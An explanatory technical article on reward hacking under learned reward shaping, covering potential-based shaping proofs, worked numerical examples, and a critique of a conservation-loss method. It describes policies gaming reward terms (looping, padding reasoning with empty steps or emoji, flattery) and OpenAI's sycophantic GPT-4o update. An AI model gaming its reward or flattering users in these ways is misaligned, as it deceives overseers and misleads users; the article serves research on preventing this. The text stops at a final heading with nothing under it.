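# Safeguards against reward hacking in learned reward shaping

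## How a learned shaping term gets exploited

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds an extra term to the reward so that the system gets useful feedback more often than the task alone would provide. Designers wrote this term by hand in early work, but developers of large language models now often learn it from data. A learned term contains errors that nobody may know about, and a system that finds one can collect the extra reward without doing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in ways that do not serve what the designers want.

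### Reinforcement learning and reward models

A reinforcement learner acts in steps. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, that picks the action in each state. One complete run is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from the run, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

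G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes at the first step and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return and has no other measure of success, so it reinforces a trick that raises the return just as it reinforces the intended solution.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. An episode is one full response. Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, so the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Typically, every reward is zero until the response is finished and receives a single score.

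For mathematics or code, a program can often compute that score by checking the answer. For most other requests no such check exists, and developers train a *reward model* as a substitute. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, a neural network that turns a prompt and a response into a number, then learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

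P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead to 95%. The score therefore predicts which response annotators would pick, which may not be the better one. The comparisons determine the scores only for the kinds of responses annotators saw.

### Why designers add a shaping term

A single score at the end of a response gives little information about which of its several hundred tokens contributed to it. On a long problem, the model may rarely receive a positive score at all, because the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, as Yang and colleagues point out. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a fifty-step solution is right about once in two hundred attempts. A shaping term gives partial credit along the way. Designers also use shaping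 terms to encourage things the main score ignores, such as a suitable length or format.

The result is the shaped reward:

shaped reward = R + αΦ

The shaped reward is R + αΦ, where R is the base reward, such as a reward model's score or a correctness check, Φ is the shaping term, and α is its weight. If response A has a higher base reward than response B, the shaped reward still favours B whenever α(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) is larger than R(A) − R(B). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns more generally that an auxiliary term with too large a weight can displace the primary objective.

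*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic example. An agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

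Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same title, illustrates the failure with a numerical example. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back again nets 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. Without discounting, the loop eventually earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. The 1999 paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping terms that are not differences of a potential function, which assigns a score to each state.

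Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their bonus by hand, so anyone who read the rule could see its flaw, at least in hindsight. A learned shaping term has no such rule to read. The network outputs a number for every input, including inputs unlike its training data, and training the policy is in effect a long search for inputs that produce high numbers. Yang and colleagues conclude that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they leave fewer degrees of freedom.

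Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics with a success reward for a correct final answer plus scores from a process reward model, a learned model that rates each reasoning step separately. The model was less accurate than one trained on the success reward alone. It had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and towards the end of its responses it produced single words or even emoji. In one response, the sensible steps scored above 0.9, but an empty step consisting of the word "ready" still scored 0.12. The return for that response reached 146.42, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

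Lowering the weight α does not fix this, because the scores add up over steps. If each empty step scores 0.12, 84 empty steps outweigh a correct answer at α = 0.1, and 834 do at α = 0.01. The fault was also detectable without any training. When Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions, the padded versions earned far more total process reward than the originals. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), other groups have found the same padding in mathematical reasoning, and models sometimes exploit the scorer in the opposite way, by writing extremely few steps.

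### Three gaps

In the circling bicycle and padded solutions examples, the policy exploits the added shaping term. A policy can also exploit the base reward, with or without shaping. A safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent another, so three gaps need separate names.

The *shaping gap* is the difference between the shaped reward and the base reward. Of the three gaps, it is the only one that shaping creates and the easiest to monitor, because the training system already computes both rewards. If the shaped reward rises while the base reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the shaping term.

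The *base-reward gap* is the difference between the base reward and the true objective, meaning what the designers want. It is harder to see because nobody can compute the true objective during training. Researchers estimate that objective with a gold score, which comes from an evaluation kept out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which the reward came from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. For about the first 240 steps, the training score and the gold score rose together. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in learned reward models, where the gap grows fairly predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

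*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a base reward can be imperfect but safe. It calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that does more than rescale the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Some gap between the base reward and the true reward is therefore normal.

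The *coverage gap* is the difference between what the policy now produces and the data used to learn the rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the gap opens because annotators judge responses from one distribution and training moves the policy to another. The reward model may then extrapolate wrongly in regions with few labels. In the paper's example, if longer answers tended to be better in the preference data, the policy can drift to needlessly long answers that still score well but are less useful to the reader.

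*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy achieved. One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. Optimising for it broke the correlation, and the true reward fell below the base policy's level. The paper's definition is stricter than the everyday sense of reward hacking, since it excludes a policy that games its reward but still earns more true reward than the base policy.

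The coverage gap contributes to the base-reward gap, because a reward model that is accurate on its training data becomes inaccurate once the policy produces responses unlike that data. But closing the coverage gap would not close the base-reward gap. If the annotators liked flattery, the reward model learned to reward it even in typical responses, and keeping the policy near those responses would not correct that.

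The main safeguards line up with the gaps as follows.

| Gap | Lies between | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping gap | Shaped reward and base reward | Conservation loss, ranking-preservation loss; also caps and schedules on the shaping term |
| Base-reward gap | Base reward and true objective | None directly; the KL penalty helps in part, by limiting the coverage gap |
| Coverage gap | The policy's outputs and the data behind the rewards | KL penalty |

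A conservation loss pushes the learned term towards having the same total over an episode whatever the policy does after the start, so that riding in circles adds no extra reward. A ranking-preservation loss penalises a shaped reward that orders pairs of outcomes differently from a trusted ordering. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, which is a fixed earlier version of the model. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses differ. Some designs use all three, including the MeRLa system in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026).

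Even a shaping term that provably cannot change which policies are optimal leaves every flaw of the base reward in place. If the base reward is highest for confident nonsense, an ideal learner will still produce confident nonsense, and good shaping may simply help it learn to do so sooner.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A well-documented case from a deployed product shows how an added reward can upset a balance that the base reward had kept. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April this behaviour had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

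OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) lists an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, among the causes of a model update's sycophancy. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's flattery.

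OpenAI does not call the ratings signal a shaping term, but it has the same structure. It is a weighted addition to a base reward, and nothing stops it from reversing which of two responses scores higher. The evidence for its role is suggestive rather than conclusive. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI gives no weights and reports no experiment that removes only the ratings signal.

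OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before launch, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and this persuaded the company to launch. But the measures OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, and a model trained to please raters will do well on that measure. To detect the problem, OpenAI would have needed a measure that did not share the added term's weakness.

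OpenAI traced a later episode more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. The company thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's own outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit.

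## Building a shaping term that cannot change the best policy

In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can prevent loops like the circling bicycle's by subtracting exactly the right amount of reward when the agent goes back. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged no matter how badly a person or a neural network scores the states. The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break by accident, and it does not cover how quickly or safely the agent learns.

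### The potential form

A potential function Φ gives each state a score, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. (Φ stood for the whole shaping term earlier. Here it has its standard meaning, and F is the shaping term.) For a step from state s to state s′,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives the discounted score of the state it enters and pays the score of the state it leaves.

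The proof adds up these payments over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its counterpart from the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the episode does end, the designer can make this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), and the policy has no influence over the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, so the policy with the highest shaped return is also the best one without shaping. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, since a policy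 falls short of the best return by the same amount with or without shaping.

This result holds for any shaping weight α, because multiplying a potential-based term by α gives another potential-based term, with potential αΦ.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in a state called *far* and can move from there to *near*. From *near*, it can go back to *far* or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a discounted return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and moving back and forth between *far* and *near* has a return of 0.

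A designer adds a naive bonus of 1 for every move from *far* to *near*. Going to the goal is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Shuttling collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

In the potential form, let Φ be 0 at *far*, 1 at *near* and 0 at the goal. Moving from *far* to *near* gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The round trip is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The step into the goal gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the direct route is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as without shaping.

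The ideal potential is the highest return the agent can expect from each state, as Klassen explains. Here that is 3.6 at *far* and 4 at *near*. Both correct moves then give a shaped reward of 0, and turning back from *near* gives −0.76, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Designers seldom know these values, so learning them from data is attractive.

### Conservative rewards

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain the theorem in *Calculus on MDPs* by analogy with physics. Gravity is a conservative force, so the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on where the path starts and ends, not on the path itself. They call a reward conservative if any two endless trajectories from the same state have the same discounted total. The definition also covers episodes that end, if the final state is treated as repeating forever.

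The cancelling sum shows that every bounded potential produces a conservative reward. Conversely, every conservative shaping term can be written using a potential, even if it was not designed from one. Suppose all trajectories from state s collect the same total, C(s). The first step collects F and the rest collects γC(s′), so C(s) = F + γC(s′). Setting Φ(s) = −C(s) and rearranging gives the potential form, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

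Jenner and colleagues also give a local test, which checks whether any two two-step routes with the same start and end states have equal total discounted shaping. If the agent in the worked example can also wait at *far*, then waiting twice and going to *near* and back are two such routes. The naive bonus gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, while the potential form gives 0 for both. A term that passes this test everywhere is conservative, provided that any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state. A learned term will rarely pass exactly, and a conservation loss penalises its distance from the nearest term that does.

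Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing about the task. Any other shaping term changes the best policy in at least some environment with some base reward. Their proof allows for the possibility that any state leads to any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential form is still the only guaranteed choice when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, for example that an agent on a grid cannot teleport. Their proof requires "distinguishing actions", which means that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them. Without that condition, a term without the potential form can be harmless, because the policy cannot influence a bonus for an outcome decided by chance alone.

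The potential form is necessary only for a guarantee that covers all tasks. In a particular task, many other terms leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if the naive bonus in the worked example is 0.1 instead of 1, reaching the goal is worth 3.7 and shuttling about 0.53. But the designer has to know the size of the base reward and every loop in the task to be sure that such a term is safe, and terms outside the potential form usually need caps, gates or schedules.

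### The end of an episode

Suppose there is also a dead end one step from *far* that gives no reward and ends the episode. A learned potential mistakenly gives it a score of 5, and the training code does not reset that score to zero. Moving there gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which is more than the 3.6 for reaching the goal. In the middle of an episode, the shaping term would subtract the 5 when the agent left the state, but here the episode ends before that can happen.

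*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away from the same state. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. The other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the goal with no reward has a shaped return of 1000, while the better goal has a shaped return of only 110.

The guarantee requires a potential of zero at the goal itself, which Grześ distinguishes from two similar but incorrect remedies. The 1999 paper required that the agent receive no shaping after the goal, and Grześ's own doctoral thesis gave no shaping on the step into the goal. If the code only skips shaping on the last step of the worked example, the agent keeps the 0.9 it earned for reaching *near*, and the direct route is worth 4.5 instead of 3.6. In a task with several routes, the policy would then favour those that pass through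 a high-scoring state just before the end.

Training does not force a learned potential to be zero at the end of an episode, so the code must set it to zero there, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Giving all terminal states the same non-zero constant c is safe when γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the leftover term γᵀc depends on the episode's length T, so a positive constant rewards finishing early and a negative one rewards delay.

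Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, deliberately keep non-zero terminal potentials. When only reaching the goal is rewarded, zero terminal potentials give every failed episode from the same start the same return, so the learner cannot tell from the returns which one came closest to the goal. They train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the base reward and supplies the final policy. They prove that this recovers the optimal policy for the base reward if the algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose.

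Time limits raise a related problem, because training software often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) sets the potential to zero at these stops too. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the ordinary potential and treats the stop as an interruption. The right choice depends on how the learner handles the stop. If the return ends there, the potential must be zero. If the learner instead adds an estimate of the rewards still to come, that estimate already includes the later subtraction of the potential, so setting the potential to zero at the stop would subtract a reward the agent never received.

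With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the leftover at the limit is at most about 4% of the largest potential. After only 10 steps, it could be about 90%. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, it does not shrink as episodes get longer.

Logging the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for every finished episode helps reveal faults of this kind, because the sum should equal −Φ(s₀). In the worked example, the sum is 0 for episodes that reach the goal and 4.5 for those that enter the dead end.

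### Discounting and reward scale

The terms cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same γ as the return. If the designer of the worked example omits γ from the shaping formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the return still discounts by 0.9, a round trip from *far* earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and endless shuttling earns about 0.53.

The opposite mistake is to shape with γ = 0.99 and then add up rewards without discounting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the sum contains an extra (1 − γ) × (−Φ) for each state the agent enters. If the potentials are negative, this extra reward grows with the length of the episode. In their grid tasks, it can reach 3.24 over a 324-step episode if the agent stays as far from the goal as it started, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. The same mistake in a language model would make the total reward depend on response length. Over a 500-token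 response, a steady potential of 1 would subtract 5 points and a steady potential of −1 would add 5.

Training software also tends to rescale rewards. Dividing every reward by the same fixed positive number preserves the ranking of policies. But the software usually divides by a running estimate that changes during training, so the amount added for entering a state and the amount subtracted for leaving it may be scaled slightly differently, in which case they cancel only approximately.

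Subtracting a running average is riskier. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), which is safe only if terminal states are exempt. Otherwise, the constant rewards or penalizes the agent for each step it stays in the episode. In the worked example, adding 0.5 to every reward, with no other shaping, makes endless shuttling worth 5 and the direct route only 4.55.

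### Potentials that change during training

The early proofs assumed a fixed potential, but a learned potential usually changes while the policy trains. Suppose *near* has a score of 1 when the agent enters it, and an update lowers the score to 0.4 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 1 on entering but loses only 0.4 on leaving.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the guarantee to this case by attaching a time to each score:

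F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping term subtracts the score that state had when the agent arrived, so the terms still cancel, whatever caused the score to change. The requirements about terminal states and bounded scores stay the same.

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which makes this bookkeeping harder. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the code updates the score of the state entered but keeps the old score of the state left, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both scores with the current potential, each stored reward has the potential form again, but the shaped reward changes after every update, and the theorem does not establish whether the learner will settle. Bahrpeyma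 also cautions that when the potential depends on the learner's parameters or data, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes them, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to extend the potential form further by converting any reward defined on a state, an action and the next state into a potential that also depends on actions and time. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the converted reward preserves optimal behaviour only for the first action of a trajectory.

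### Language and vision models as potentials

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model break a task into subgoals and rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. They use the rating as a potential and argue that bad ratings can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

The proof needs bounded scores. With γ = 0.9, a score that doubled at every step would give the agent a shaping reward of 0.8 times its current score each time, and these rewards would grow without limit. Hounwanou and colleagues therefore force each rating into the range from 0 to 1. They warn that the shaping stops being strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the model's outputs are malformed or out of range, but they do not derive this threshold. Even a nonsensical rating cancels if the code requests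 it once per visit, adds it when the agent arrives, and subtracts the same number when the agent leaves. If the code instead requests a new rating when the agent leaves and the two differ, the difference stays in the return.

Their formula, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), also has a gap, because it rates both states of a step against the same subgoal g. When the agent completes a subgoal, the next step rates the state it has reached against a new subgoal, so the two ratings of that state do not cancel. If the state scores 1 for the old subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps a bonus for the switch, and it could collect that bonus repeatedly if it can make subgoals recur. Rating s′ against the subgoal used in the next step would restore the potential form.

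Hounwanou and colleagues used a three-state task to test four potentials, one of them 20 times as large as the base reward, and the best policy stayed the same each time. But when they set the potential to 1 everywhere, they included the terminal state, which gave the best policy a shaped value of 0.71 instead of the −0.1 it would have had with a terminal potential of zero. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck, because with a potential of −3 everywhere, including the terminal state, staying at the start forever is worth 2 and finishing the task is worth only 1.47. Their only training run had shaping switched off because the language model was too slow, so it did not test the guarantee.

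Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms with a learned potential. A small vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and chose the image in each pair that showed the task closer to completion. A neural network learned scores from these choices. The code squashed the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set them to zero in terminal states. It also recomputed all stored shaping rewards after each update.

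The labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks. On four of those tasks, the model chose the second image in more than 80% of comparisons. Training with the potential still beat training on the base reward alone in every task, though only slightly where the labels were no better than chance. Adding the same kind of learned score directly to the base reward worked about as well in two tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning and could lead to worse final policies.

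Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a simulated labeller of known accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. Even when every label was wrong, the agent still learned to open the door. Labels with under 50% accuracy tended to slow early learning, and clear gains began at about 60%. The theorem predicts this pattern, because bad scores lengthen training but do not change the best policy.

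### Learning speed and safety

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why a potential affects learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. The paper compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both correct their estimates by the same amounts. In the worked example, a shaped learner that moves from *near* back to *far* has an estimate of 0 for that move and receives −1. An unshaped learner that starts from the potentials has an estimate of 1 and receives 0. Both lower their estimate by the same amount.

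The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between the estimates within a state, as it does under most common rules. A potential is thus a set of initial guesses that experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, estimates that start too low can make the search exponentially long, whereas optimistic ones keep it manageable in deterministic environments. The equivalence is exact for algorithms that store estimates in a table, but it does not automatically extend to neural networks, and it fails for potentials that change over time.

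Even adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can affect how quickly an agent learns. The best policy stays the same, but the constant changes how the shaping rewards compare with the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave agents the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Discounting can also give a shaping reward the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with potential 1 receives a negative shaping reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 0.01.

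Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects with 160 training runs, 10 for each of 16 combinations of task, view and reward. Their agents had to cross small grids from one corner to the other in MiniGrid, a standard set of navigation tasks. A barrier with one opening blocked the way, a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode, and the agents had no memory and saw only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 squares. Each agent trained for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Within each combination of task and view, only the reward differed.

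The study compared the base reward alone with two potentials. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. A naive bonus added reward for each reduction in straight-line distance and subtracted none for moving away. The learning score below is the average success rate over all of training, so it is higher when the agent learns early. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

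| Measure, task and view | Base reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning score, wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Learning score, wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| Learning score, lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Learning score, lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| Early deaths, lava, 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
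| Early deaths, lava, 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned either task. They circled until time ran out, collecting 11.0 to 11.5 points of shaping per episode. Agents with the straight-line potential, which uses the same distances, collected 2.05 to 2.50 when they ran out of time. The naive agents also died least often in lava, so a low death rate alone would have been a misleading sign of success.

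The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because it pointed to the opening, which the unaided agents had trouble finding. The advantage over the base reward was clear with the small view (p = 0.007) but borderline with the large one (p = 0.0499). The potential gave the agents information from a full map that they could not see, so the gain did not come from the form of the reward alone. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the small view.

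The terminal rule causes the early deaths. All potentials before the end are negative and the terminal potential is zero, so stepping into lava gives the agent a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a full episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential next to lava, 56.3% of early episodes with the large view still ended in death. In a simulator these deaths only waste training time, but a physical robot could be damaged before it learned the safe policy.

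Three of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential and the small view never learned the wall task, although all 10 agents without shaping did. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). When potentials are negative, discounting creates a small positive reward at each step, which seemed a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the per-step reward into a penalty. Two of 10 agents still never learned the task, so the per-step reward alone does not explain the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the small view may make the shaped values too hard to estimate, or that reward rescaling may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation.

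## Conservation constraints when the output is text

Conservative shaping stops an agent from profiting by leaving a state and coming back to it. A language model never comes back to a state, because each token it writes makes the text longer. For text, the guarantee that shaping won't change which answer is best depends on the potential of the finished answer. If training doesn't constrain that potential, a learned shaping term can satisfy a conservation constraint exactly and still give a worse answer the highest reward.

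### Text as a tree

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and two texts that have diverged never become the same again. The states of text generation therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root, and exactly one path leads to each finished answer.

Different tokens never lead to the same text later, so text generation forms a tree, and on a tree every rule for rewarding tokens is potential-based. For example, if a rule gives 1 point for each compliment, the potential of a text can be its total points so far. With γ = 1, the reward for each token is then the potential after it minus the potential before it. This construction would fail on a grid, where two routes to the same square can have different totals. The local test from Jenner and colleagues compares two routes between the same states. It requires that different moves can later lead to a common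 state, which is false for text, so the test has nothing to compare and the compliment rule passes.

The compliment rule is harmful because the model still holds the points when the answer ends.

### What a conservation loss allows

MeRLa uses a small neural network to score whole answers. The network takes in numerical representations of the prompt and the finished answer and outputs one score, F(x, y), which the system multiplies by α and adds to the base reward. Chu tries to make this score conservative by tying it to a potential for each partial answer. If Φₜ is the potential of the prompt x plus the first t tokens of an n-token answer y, the required form is

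F(x, y) = (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁)

The conservation loss is the average squared distance between the network's score and the nearest score of this form:

conservation loss = average of [F(x, y) − F\*(x, y)]²

Here F\* comes from a least-squares fit, which picks the potentials that make the distance as small as possible.

With γ = 1, the middle terms cancel, leaving F(x, y) = Φₙ − Φ₀. Each finished answer is a separate state, so Φₙ can take a different value for each one. Whatever the scorer, setting Φₙ to its output and every earlier potential to zero therefore gives an exact fit with zero loss. With γ below 1, setting Φₙ to the output divided by γ has the same effect.

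Suppose a good answer has a base reward of 1.0 and a flattering answer has 0.8, while the learned scorer gives them 0.2 and 1.4. With α = 0.3, as in MeRLa, the shaped rewards are 1.0 + 0.06 = 1.06 and 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22. The flattering answer now has the higher reward, but the conservation loss is still zero.

If the designer fixes the terminal potential at zero and γ = 1, the sum becomes −Φ₀, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. MeRLa's main training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes any such constant. If Φ₀ is 0.5, the two rewards fall to 0.85 and 0.65, and their average falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Each reward is still 0.1 away from the average, so the shaping has no effect on training.

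Under this stricter rule, the loss measures how much the scorer distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. In the example, the nearest permitted scorer gives both answers 0.8, so the loss is 0.6² = 0.36. Reducing the loss to zero would erase every such difference the scorer had learned. A whole-answer scorer therefore cannot be conservative and also change which answers to a prompt score higher.

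According to Chu's Theorem 1, the optimal policy stays the same for any γ between 0 and 1. The justification in the proof sketch is that the total shaping depends only on the initial and terminal states, and therefore not on the policy. But the terminal state is the finished answer, which the policy generates, and the theorem does not fix that state's potential. MeRLa also trains the shaped reward to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. A score that is the same for every answer to a prompt could not help with that, so the terminal potentials are presumably not fixed in practice.

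Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only at zero loss, but the example shows that even zero loss is not enough. The reported final loss of 0.0034 is weak evidence of safety. Chu multiplies a residual of 0.003 by α to get a maximum ranking change of 0.001. But the loss is an average of squares, so a typical deviation is its square root, about 0.06, or 0.017 after multiplying by α. The largest deviation could be much bigger, and a policy trained to maximize its score would tend to find it.

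Scoring several answers to the same prompt is a direct check on whether the terminal potential is constrained. If the scores differ widely while the conservation loss is near zero, the terminal potential is unconstrained.

When γ is below 1, the formula also adds up the token terms without discounting them, so the total depends on response length even when the terminal potential is zero. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 1 and α = 0.3, a 500-token answer loses 1.2 points more than a 100-token answer, six times the gap between the good answer and the flattering one. Setting γ to 1 or weighting the term for token t by γᵗ⁻¹ removes the problem.

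### A proof for thinking rewards

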